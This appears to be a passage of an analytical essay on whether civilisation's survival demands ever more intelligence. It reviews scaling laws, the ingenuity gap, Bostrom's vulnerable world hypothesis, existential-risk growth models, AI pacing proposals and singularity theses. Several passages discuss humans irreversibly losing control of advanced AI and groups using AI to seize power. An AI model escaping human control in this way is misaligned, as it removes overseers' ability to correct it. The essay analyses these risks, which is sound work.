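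That calculation requires an infinite population too. With actual population figures, a global city of everyone alive would have about a quarter as much time as a city of one million. The UN expects population to peak at a little over 10 billion this century, which would hardly shorten the deadline any further. Wong and Bartlett might answer that machines count too, since they expect exchanges between machines to become more important and perhaps to raise the exponent.

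They list the assumptions behind this argument, including that the city equation is correct and that it applies to a connected world. There is only one world, so nobody can compare it with larger and smaller ones to find its exponent. The equation describes population growth, which kept slowing as the internet spread.

### When problems outrun the people who solve them

Other writers have reached similar conclusions without the city equation. The Polish author Stanisław Lem wrote *Summa Technologiae* in the early 1960s. According to Afflictor's *Our Society Will Approach An ‘Information Barrier'*, Lem argued that science and technology would grow until they produced more information than human brains could interpret and act on. Beyond this "information barrier", exponential growth would end, and civilisation would fall into a crisis from which it might never fully recover. Nautilus' *The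 Book No One Read* concludes that civilisation can avoid decay only if humans become obsolete in one way or another.

The number of scientific papers grew about sixteenfold between 1900 and 1960, but hardly anyone needs to read them all. Sixteen specialists can each read a sixteenth, as long as each can find what the others know.

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen explains how people come to share knowledge in this way, often without planning to. An animal that crosses a field flattens the grass and makes the route easier for the next, until there is a clear path that none of them designed. Ants leave scent trails that serve as the colony's memory of where food is. Roads, rules and encyclopedias work similarly, because each person adds a little to something that later guides everyone. Drivers at a junction don't have to negotiate with each other, because the traffic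 lights determine who goes first.

Heylighen also describes how technology does more and more with less effort and material. Some irrigation systems use sensors in the leaves to measure how much water a plant needs, then deliver it straight to the roots. A farmer with such a system may need less skill at judging how much to water than one who digs ditches, although someone else has to understand the sensors.

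Heylighen thinks problems remain, partly because the internet grew faster than the institutions that could organise it. A useful discovery may get lost among less relevant material. Reducing friction also lets the effects of an action spread further, as when a ball hit along a smooth table sets many others moving. A failure that one town could once contain may now reach many countries. Shared tools make life easier for individuals, but somebody may therefore have to watch over a much larger system.

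#### The ingenuity gap

The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon asked whether institutions can improve quickly enough. *The Ingenuity Gap* (Homer-Dixon, 1995) focused on poor countries facing shortages of natural resources. In a later talk that Carnegie Endowment (2000) summarised, he distinguished technical ingenuity, such as new inventions, from social ingenuity, such as markets and other institutions. Technical ingenuity often depends on social ingenuity, because companies do less research where nobody enforces property rights.

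An ingenuity gap opens when the need for ingenuity rises faster than the supply. Resource shortages can raise the need while reducing the supply. According to *The ingenuity gap*, they set interest groups and elites against one another, which obstructs the reforms that would relieve the shortages. A drought, for example, makes it more urgent to share a river fairly, but also gives every district a stronger reason to keep its water.

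Problem-solving could plausibly fail in this way just when people need it most. But Homer-Dixon defines the need as whatever ingenuity it takes to maintain a certain standard of living, and a country can fall short of that and still exist. He predicts that a serious, lasting shortfall will lead to declining well-being and perhaps civil unrest, which are harmful but don't amount to a society's collapse.

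#### Diminishing returns to complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in 1988 that solving problems can itself cause a society to collapse. LePoire's *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* summarises Tainter's view as being that societies collapse when the burdens of additional complexity outweigh its benefits.

A hypothetical kingdom appoints officials to manage its grain, and each eats 4 tonnes a year. The first saves 10 tonnes from rot and theft, the second 7, the third 5 and the fourth 3. The kingdom is 9 tonnes better off with all four than with none, but it would be 10 tonnes better off with only three. If it appoints another official for every new problem, it will eventually have nothing left over for a bad year.

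This is almost the opposite of the city treadmill, where each addition brings in more than the last. Both could be true, since a larger population can become more productive while its administration becomes more wasteful. But the city needs another innovation, while the kingdom needs fewer officials. Collapse in Tainter's sense is a rapid loss of social complexity, so people may survive it, as many Maya did.

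LePoire expects a slowdown in technology to reduce the strain, because people would have more time to test what they build and fewer skills would become obsolete. Complicated knowledge can also become simpler to use. For example, teenagers now learn calculus at school, though only a few people understood it in the seventeenth century.

#### Change that keeps accelerating

In Erasmatazz's *Capacity for Change* (2025), the game designer Chris Crawford argues briefly that no civilisation can keep up with accelerating change. He says that genes take tens of thousands of generations to adapt a species to a major change, while culture takes only a handful, or about a century. Both can adapt only so fast, and if change keeps accelerating, it must eventually exceed any fixed limit.

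Crawford argues that the limit stays fixed because competition removes spare capacity. A company that offered to build a nuclear power station in Nevada with walls against tsunamis would lose the contract to a cheaper rival. An animal with a larger stomach than it needs has to carry and feed the excess without any benefit. Similarly, a species that can adapt faster than its surroundings change will lose to one without the extra ability, because selection can't act on an ability's future usefulness.

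The mathematics is right, and spare capacity would give a society surprisingly little extra time. If the pace of change doubled every 20 years, a society able to cope with ten times today's pace would be overwhelmed in about 66 years, and one able to cope with a thousand times today's pace in about 200.

But the limit on how fast a species or society can adapt isn't fixed. Crawford describes culture as a much faster way of adapting than genes, and schools, research institutes and computers have made it faster still. In Lenski's experiment, about half of the twelve populations of *E. coli* evolved much higher mutation rates than their ancestor, although Crawford considers it implausible that a species could evolve an adjustable mutation rate. People can also pay for protection in advance, as with insurance and fire brigades, although Crawford is right that competition often discourages this.

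History is also evidence against his figure of a century. The twentieth century brought cars, antibiotics, computers and nuclear weapons within a lifetime or two, and the world's population nearly quadrupled. Most societies adapted, though badly in many ways.

People produce most of the change in their civilisation, though Crawford treats it as something that happens to them. They tend to take on more until they are close to the limit of what they can handle. A company that handles its orders easily accepts more orders, and drivers with better brakes may drive faster. If people were twice as capable, they might have built a civilisation that was twice as hard to run. They would feel just as overwhelmed, which may be why Adams in 1904, Lem in the 1960s and Crawford in 2025 could all believe that the mind was falling behind.

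If that is how it works, the strain is permanent but needn't be fatal, because people slow down when they can't cope, as an overloaded company does when it turns orders away. Slowing down protects people only if they notice the limit in time and can still turn back. Farmers in ancient southern Mesopotamia irrigated their fields for centuries while salt slowly built up in the soil, and by the time yields fell, whole cities depended on the harvest. A mistake that destroys a society at once gives no chance to slow down either, and powerful weapons make such mistakes easier.

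### Stepping off the treadmill

Wong and Bartlett think that a civilisation can escape burnout by making stability and wellbeing its main aim instead of growth, a change they call homeostatic awakening. The civilisation must understand where it is heading before it collapses, and then work out how to change course in time. It may fail at either stage. Civilisations that succeed would have no reason to spread across the galaxy, so the hypothesis would also explain why we haven't seen any.

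Wong and Bartlett's examples of "mini-awakenings" are the international ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling. In each case, people recognised a danger and agreed to limit something, but none of these societies gave up growth. Factories went on making refrigerators with other chemicals, so the ozone agreement could equally be an example of timely innovation. Bhutan comes closer to giving up growth, because its government aims to increase "Gross National Happiness" instead of economic output, but they concede that such a small country may be a special case.

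Awakening still takes intelligence, since a civilisation has to model its own future well enough to see the danger. But once a civilisation has awakened, it only has to maintain that state, not repeat the process faster and faster. Awakening may not even have to be deliberate. Population growth slowed because couples had smaller families, and hardly any of them did so to avoid a singularity.

Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, also recommends giving up the pursuit of growth. He argues that innovation creates new problems as well as greater efficiency, so a society that relies on ever faster innovation will run into the "limited reaction capacity of people and institutions". His model shows how the amount of innovation a society needs depends on its growth. Once the effects of any change in prices have faded, and while efficiency is far from its physical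 limit, energy use changes each year by about

(1 − λ)r − h.

Here r is the growth rate of production, λ measures how strongly experience improves efficiency, and h is the improvement that arrives regardless of production. If λ is 0.3 and h is 1% a year, a value that Pueyo takes from US cost data, then energy use rises by 1.1% a year when production grows by 3%, and falls by 0.3% when production grows by 1%. The same pace of invention is therefore enough to keep energy use from rising at 1% growth, but not at 3%.

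#### Predicting the future together

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *SAVE 2050*, fear that advanced AI, runaway urban growth and environmental tipping points could all arrive in the same period. They propose a worldwide system for collective prediction to bring about homeostatic awakening. People, institutions and AI systems would register forecasts with the evidence and assumptions behind them. Simulations would combine these into several possible futures, which anyone could search much like the web. The system would reward forecasts that came true and regularly rebuild its projections from new facts.

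Part of this is feasible. Zhang and colleagues report that AI systems now forecast about as well as active human forecasters, for about a dollar per good forecast. But one of their sample questions is about the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing on the evening of 5 July 2050. Small errors in a weather forecast grow so fast that nobody can predict a particular evening's weather more than a few weeks ahead, and adding more forecasters won't change that. At best, the system could estimate how warm Beijing's summers are likely to be.

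Forecasters also need a reason to be careful about events 24 years away. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring them at intervals against other forecasters and letting them sell their positions, as traders do with futures contracts. They admit that noise and sentiment may dominate when the scores can't be checked against the true answer. They also warn that many AI forecasters could share the same errors, that a trusted prediction of disaster might cause a panic, and that whoever controlled the system could claim to speak for humanity.

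Even excellent forecasts wouldn't be enough. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy ozone, but governments didn't agree to limit them until 1987. If Homer-Dixon is right, the ability to agree is often scarcer than the ability to forecast, and better forecasts improve it only a little.

#### What happens when growth stops

The city equation gives a deadline only for a growing population. Bettencourt and colleagues state this condition, writing that major innovations must come faster "to sustain continued growth". A population would need ever faster innovation to survive only if it could not survive without growing.

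The equation does make stopping growth look dangerous, but the effect is small. When the exponent β is above 1, a city whose output exactly covers its upkeep is unstable, because losing a few people lowers output per person and drives the population down further. At a β of 1.15, a city that loses 10% of its people loses only about 1.6% of its output per person. Those who remain can avoid collapse by living on 1.6% less, unless they already have barely enough to stay alive. Japan's population has fallen by about 4% from its peak. By the same calculation, its output per person should have dropped by 0.6%, but it has risen.

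The equation also assumes that a city spends everything beyond upkeep on adding people. A rich city can instead spend the surplus on shorter working hours, better hospitals or a food reserve, and some of these also make it safer.

A society that has stopped growing still needs to solve problems. Its mines run out, its crops catch new diseases and its bridges rust. If these problems arrive at a steady rate, keeping up with them may be demanding, but the society doesn't need to solve them ever faster.

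Competition is the best remaining reason to think that growth and survival are linked. A country that stops growing while its neighbours continue may eventually become too weak to defend itself, much as foragers lost land to farmers. It might therefore have to keep up to survive as a state, though its people might survive even if the state did not. The pressure would come from its neighbours' growth, which they could agree to slow.

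## Whether more powerful technology takes more intelligence to survive

A village that acquired a nuclear bomb would be in more danger, even if village life became no more complicated. So there is a simpler argument for ever greater intelligence, which doesn't need premise 1. As tools become more powerful, a single mistake or act of malice can do more harm, so people can survive fewer of either. If tools keep gaining power, people will need better and better judgement to avoid destroying themselves.

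More dangerous technology doesn't always take more intelligence to handle safely. A loaded gun is more dangerous than a kitchen knife, but locking it in a cabinet takes hardly more intelligence than putting the knife in a drawer. The intelligence needed depends on what makes a technology dangerous and whether a simple safeguard can control the danger.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he credits luck rather than careful policy.

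To show how dangerous a new technology might be, Bostrom changes a fact about physics. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, couldn't have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. A government could close its physics departments, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities had burned, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning them.

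The danger grows with the number of people who could build such a bomb, even if no individual becomes more likely to use one. Suppose that anyone able to build one has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. If 1,000 people are able to, the chance of an attack that year is 0.1%. If a million are, it is 63%, and if everyone alive is, the world should expect about 8,300 attacks a year.

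Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and countries can't reliably solve shared problems when their own security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, with many acting out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. This falls short of extinction, since about seven billion people could still be alive afterwards.

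He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive force | A nuclear standoff in which striking first is safe |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
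| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Hidden risks best support premise 3, because people who overlook one may not survive to learn from the mistake. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it wouldn't. In 1954 American scientists expected a new bomb to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the error was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

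Understanding helps less with the other vulnerabilities. Two governments may both know that a nuclear war would be a disaster, and each may still strike first for fear that the other will. A driver can know exactly what exhaust fumes do to the climate and still need to drive to work. Bostrom lists four general remedies: restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. None of the four obviously requires cleverer people, although running a good police force or a world treaty takes some intelligence.

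Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false. Even if it is true, the intelligence needed to survive may not grow without bound. Once the world had good enough policing and governance, it might only have to maintain them. The requirement would keep rising only if new inventions kept defeating whatever arrangements people had made. Inventions can also cancel each other out, which is easy to miss when they are pictured as separate balls. Bostrom does note that a vulnerability can close when someone develops an affordable protection against it.

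### A lower bar for attackers

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed the worry about malicious individuals in a joke he called Moore's Law for Mad Science. Under this law, "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every 18 months (the wording in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*).

IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world were 160 today, about 260,000 people would meet it. If the minimum fell to 150 in 15 years and 140 in 30, about 3.6 million people and then 32 million would meet it. Most of them wouldn't want to destroy anything, but the number who did would presumably grow in proportion.

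If attacks come to require less intelligence, it doesn't follow that defense requires more. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and the check works the same way whether the customer's IQ is 160 or 120. The less able customer is probably easier to catch. Bostrom suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. Such a rule would not have to become more sophisticated each time the minimum IQ in the joke fell by a point.

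Defenders have to become more reliable because they face more attempts. If 100 people try each year and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding, the yearly risk is about 1%. If 10,000 people try, the defenders must reduce each person's chance to one in a million to keep the risk at 1%. That might take better detective work, but it might only take more inspectors, or buffers such as filtered air and vaccine stockpiles.

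Defenders need more intelligence if attacks become more varied or ingenious, since a list of known sequences won't catch a new one. AI could help attackers devise such attacks, but it could also help defenders. The outcome depends on which side gains more from it, which we can't infer from Yudkowsky's joke.

### Whether the danger rises and then falls

Surviving for ever requires the yearly risk to fall fast enough, as Eubanks's hard drives illustrated. Whether the risk rises or falls also matters over much shorter periods. In the table, the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and then stays the same, grows by 2% a year or shrinks by 2% a year.

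| | Yearly risk after a century | Chance of lasting 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.10% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| Rising | 0.72% | 73% | 7% | none |
| Falling | 0.01% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

The three paths differ little over the first century, so a civilisation could be on the worst of them for a long time with little sign of it. Nobody knows the real starting risk either. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

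The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a reason to expect the risk to rise and then fall. In their model, better technology lets people consume more but also makes the world more dangerous. People can reduce the danger by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. In their main simulation, the yearly risk is proportional to

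A·x².

Here A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. If they always enjoy all of it, doubling A doubles the risk. If they instead keep consuming what they did before and put the whole gain into safety, x falls to a half and the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves.

A poor society doesn't pay for safety at first. It has better uses for its money, and it values its future less because it expects to remain fairly poor for some time. As people get richer, an extra meal or car matters less to them, and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. At some point they start paying for safety, and the risk peaks and then declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve. Economists also use the name Kuznets curve for the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

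The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The yearly risk reaches 0.1% today, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2049 and then declines, in the long run halving about every 170 years. The chance of never suffering such a catastrophe from today onwards is about 65%.

#### Faster or slower

If the danger comes from having a technology, such as a stockpile of warheads, each extra year at a dangerous level adds to the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip ten dangerous years. Stopping technological progress forever would eventually be fatal, since the yearly risk would never fall. They point out that even going back to the world of 1924 would mostly mean living through the nuclear standoffs again.

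The danger may instead come from introducing new technologies, in which case the safest choice is to stop introducing them. If people don't stop, speed may make no difference, because ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk are equally dangerous in one year or in ten. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) take the stronger position that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

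Their results depend on several conditions. When people's consumption doubles, the value of a little more consumption must fall by more than half. Otherwise they never spend enough on safety, and catastrophe is certain eventually. A society that puts all the gains from new technology into safety must also end up safer. If it doesn't, people can survive only by giving up consumption entirely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments strike the best balance between consumption and safety, and they concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. In an early version of the paper that he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grew strongly with the size of the economy and safety research quickly became less productive.

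According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that consumption causes the danger in that early model, whereas the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. The 2024 model partly addresses this by letting technology cause the danger directly. Another objection, from the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that hurrying through a period of high risk is a bad plan if the risk peaks high enough to kill everyone before the period ends, as it might with advanced AI. Spending more on safety at the same rate of growth would lower the risk.

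*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a world run by advanced AI in which nobody acts to reduce the risk of extinction. Faster growth then makes extinction more likely. In one version, the yearly risk rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds the same small amount to it every year. Even this slow rise makes long-term survival unlikely. If the risk started at zero and rose by 0.01 percentage points a year, the chance of surviving 100 years would be about 60%, and the chance of surviving 300 years about 1%.

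In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the societies that survive become safer by spending more on safety, not by becoming more intelligent. Wealth can replace some of the intelligence that survival requires, but people still have to find out what the dangers are, and the model assumes that they already know what to spend the money on. A government in 1960 could have spent any amount on safety without protecting the ozone layer, because nobody knew until 1974 that refrigerator gases threatened it.

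### Industrialisation as a terminal phase

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) expects no such decline in risk and argues that industrialisation began the final phase of human history. In his view, industrialisation required at least six difficult steps, including a large population, smaller families with better-educated children, and cheap energy. He compares these steps to the mutations a cell must accumulate before it turns cancerous. He estimates that the last step was in place by about 1700. Since 1750 the world economy has doubled about every 38 years, and he expects it to keep growing until it overwhelms its host, as a tumour does.

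The six steps are an assumption that the data don't support. When Naudé fitted his formula to existing estimates of world output between the years 1 and 1700, it gave 0.6 steps. He kept the assumption of six and worked out what output would have had to be for the formula to give six.

He uses several methods to estimate how long humanity has left. One assumes that we are probably not living at the very beginning or end of industrial civilisation. If it is 326 years old and we are in the middle 95% of its life, it has between 8 and about 12,700 years left. This calculation uses no information about how dangerous industry is, and it would give the same answer for a university founded in 1700.

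Another method counts births. If about 117 billion people have been born so far and we are equally likely to be in the first or second half of everyone who will ever live, there is an even chance that no more than another 117 billion will follow. At today's 134 million births a year, reaching that number would take about 870 years. Naudé notes that it would take much longer if birth rates fell, until around the year 5475 in one of his examples. By this method, fewer births would appear to prolong humanity's existence even if people did nothing to make themselves safer.

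He also calculates that if a superintelligent AI raised economic growth to 35% a year, waste heat would boil the oceans in about 26 years. But he multiplies 0.35 by 0.9 and writes down 0.35, and the correct figure is about 30 years, which he also gives elsewhere in the paper. By then the world would be using 12,000 times as much energy as today, and people would have had to ignore the rising heat for years. Limits on growth are a reason to expect growth to end, but people can survive without economic growth.

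Naudé's strongest point is that a constant yearly chance of nuclear war, however small, makes one certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would agree but answer that the chance need not stay constant. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will keep making the world safer, and counting the steps to the Industrial Revolution can't resolve it.

### Dangers that technology has reduced

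There is direct evidence that technology has made some things much safer. By the usual estimates, floods, droughts, storms and earthquakes killed roughly half a million people a year in the 1920s and around 50,000 a year in the 2010s. The population nearly quadrupled while deaths fell, so the risk per person dropped by about 97%. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before age five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, but nobody has caught it naturally since 1977.

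Most of the people who are safer because of technology didn't have to become more intelligent. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2007 a cyclone of similar strength killed fewer than 5,000 there, because forecasters predicted it and volunteers with megaphones sent people to concrete shelters. A family in a shelter needs to know less about the weather than a fishing family once did, though the few forecasters need to know much more.

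However, these dangers strike often and kill only some of the people they threaten, so survivors can learn from each disaster. The decline in storm deaths is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural events have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Technology has made ordinary life safer, but if their figure of 0.1% a year for man-made catastrophes is anywhere near right, it has also made the worst outcome hundreds of times more likely.

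### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that new technology may be dangerous because of how fast it arrives as well as how powerful it is. If AI systems take over much of research, they could produce a century of technological progress in ten years or less. New weapons, new ways to seize power and new questions about the rights of AI systems might then arrive within a few years of each other.

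If technology advanced ten times faster, people and institutions would not speed up to match. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, and at ten times the speed it would have lasted 31 hours. Governments took thirteen years to act on the warning about the ozone layer, and in that time 130 years' worth of new technology would appear. Elections would still come every four or five years, and a judge would still need months to hear a difficult case.

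MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could leave some of these problems for later AI systems to solve, but not all. Some decisions will have lasting effects before AI is good enough to help with them, for example if a small group uses AI to take control of a country. They recommend preparing early, and using AI to help people reason and make decisions as soon as it can.

This is perhaps the best argument that survival will require more than human intelligence. If a century's dangers arrive in a decade and nobody can slow them down, governments without AI's help will probably miss some of them. But AI would then be causing the need for more intelligence as well as meeting it. People who rely on AI advice have to know that it is sound, which is hard to check when time is short. The need also depends on how fast the dangers arrive, which companies and governments can partly control.

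### Doing without more intelligence

Some protective technologies reduce the judgement that people need. Until the mid-1960s, as Bostrom recounts, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Then both superpowers acquired nuclear forces that could survive an attack, especially missiles on submarines. A government that knows it can retaliate tomorrow doesn't have to decide in the next few minutes. This more powerful technology made the decision easier, though a new way to track submarines could make it harder again. Bostrom also thinks that there may be no protection against some dangers, possibly including nuclear weapons.

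Agreements can also reduce the intelligence needed to survive. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties. Negotiating those treaties took skill, but most of the countries that gave up the option of building a bomb have needed no special foresight to remain without one.

Slowing technology as a whole looks much less promising. Bostrom argues that it would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing one technology is more realistic, and in 2026 several people proposed slowing AI.

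#### Pacing AI

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the risk that each leading AI company may create. The example cap is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A single company at that cap every month would create a risk of about 11% over a year.

Gan models a company whose AI has just become able to do all its software engineering. At full speed, its AI would surpass top human experts at nearly all mental work 18 months later, with a 75% chance that humans would irreversibly lose control along the way. The last system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the work would take at least about 17 months. The company can't delay indefinitely,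 because a rival would catch up after about a year's delay.

Gan's solution is to do the safety research first, with all the company's computers, and then develop the AI at the usual speed. The delay helps because the company's computing power doubles every six months. A company that starts a year late can develop the AI at that speed with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

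In this model, danger grows much faster than the knowledge needed to contain it. Each doubling of danger requires one more halving, so exponentially growing danger requires only steady learning. This is the logarithmic case from the earlier comparison of how requirements grow. But Gan assumes this relationship by measuring safety knowledge in halvings, and stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. The other numbers are mostly the AI Futures Project's judgements. If each halving turned out to be harder than the last, steady learning would not be enough.

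On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of the AI company OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Such an agreement would be meant to keep survival from requiring more than people can manage.

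They would set such limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower number means better predictions. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival company, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a perplexity limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and could make it far more capable without improving its text predictions. So the two companies seem closer on the idea of pacing than on how to measure it, and a limit that companies can evade might be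 worse than none if it made people feel safe.

### Whether wisdom and cooperation count

Treaties, shelters and limits on AI all involve people thinking and working together, so someone could argue that they are forms of intelligence rather than alternatives to it. Yudkowsky (2006) warns against equating intelligence with "book smarts" and points out that social skill and good judgement are cognitive too. Groups can also be intelligent, and a group that foresees an arms race and agrees to avoid it is more intelligent than one that doesn't.

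That is a reasonable way to use the word, but if we call everything that helps people survive intelligence, then survival requires intelligence by definition. We then learn nothing about whether people need to become better at predicting the world. Suppose two countries would both be safer if neither built a new weapon, and both know it. Better predictions won't help them if neither can verify what the other is doing. Inspectors would help, and the countries may not need to understand anything new to let them in.

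Wisdom also includes caring about the right things, which is different from knowing how to get them. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people who care more about the future, like richer people, start paying for safety earlier, even though they are no better at predicting what will happen.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed some of the most intelligent scientists of their time. Many of them had justified joining by their fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, yet they kept working after Germany's defeat. Szilard argued for demonstrating the bomb over an uninhabited area before using it on a city, but failed to persuade the government. People still disagree about who was right, but the two sides disagreed more about how they were willing to use the bomb than about its effects.

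## The technological singularity thesis

Intelligence may also grow for reasons unrelated to survival. According to the technological singularity thesis, machine intelligence will eventually pass human intelligence, and change will then happen faster than humans can understand it. But people use "singularity" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### Three theses with one name

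The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology, which seemed to be speeding up towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a similar thesis that extends curves of past progress into the future.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. He was a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, and he reasoned that animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out ideas in their heads. Machines that did the same at much higher speed would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. At that point "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers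 had noticed first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they couldn't imagine. He said he would be surprised if this change came before 2005 or after 2030.

The third thesis comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people had to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought someone would probably build it before 2000.

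Exponential growth doesn't imply a horizon beyond which the future is unpredictable, or an explosion in which machines design ever smarter machines. An exponential curve is as easy to extend after its fiftieth doubling as after its first. Chips improved exponentially for decades while people designed them, so exponential progress doesn't require machines that design their successors. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil's and Vinge's theses conflict, since Kurzweil makes detailed forecasts for the period after machines overtake people, and Vinge thought such forecasts were impossible.

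Sam Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he described it as "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. He was describing the first thesis, which could be true without the other two.

Vinge's horizon also doesn't rule out every prediction. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, people might be able to predict that a superhuman machine would need electricity, even if they couldn't predict what it would invent.

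#### A singularity from complexity itself

Some people argue for a singularity from the whole history of complexity, starting from premise 1. They hold that local complexity has always accelerated in a few small pockets of the universe, and that in our own pocket it is heading towards infinity. In their view, computers would become smaller, faster and denser until they resembled black holes, and might then create new universes in which the growth could continue.

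Critics have answered that a formula that breaks down at some date can't be used to predict what happens afterwards, including whether new universes appear. They also argue that the cause of a trend, once known, is a better guide to the future than the trend itself. Chips improved largely because engineers made transistors smaller, and a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. One person may expect progress to stop there, and another may expect unknown physics to let it continue. Both would have predicted the same past progress, so that progress isn't evidence for one view over the other.

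### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
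2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

If all three are true, AI++ will also arrive within centuries. Chalmers makes every step conditional on the absence of "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest.

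Chalmers defends premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to build something that does what it does. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. AI now proves conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so this premise needs much less defending than it did then.

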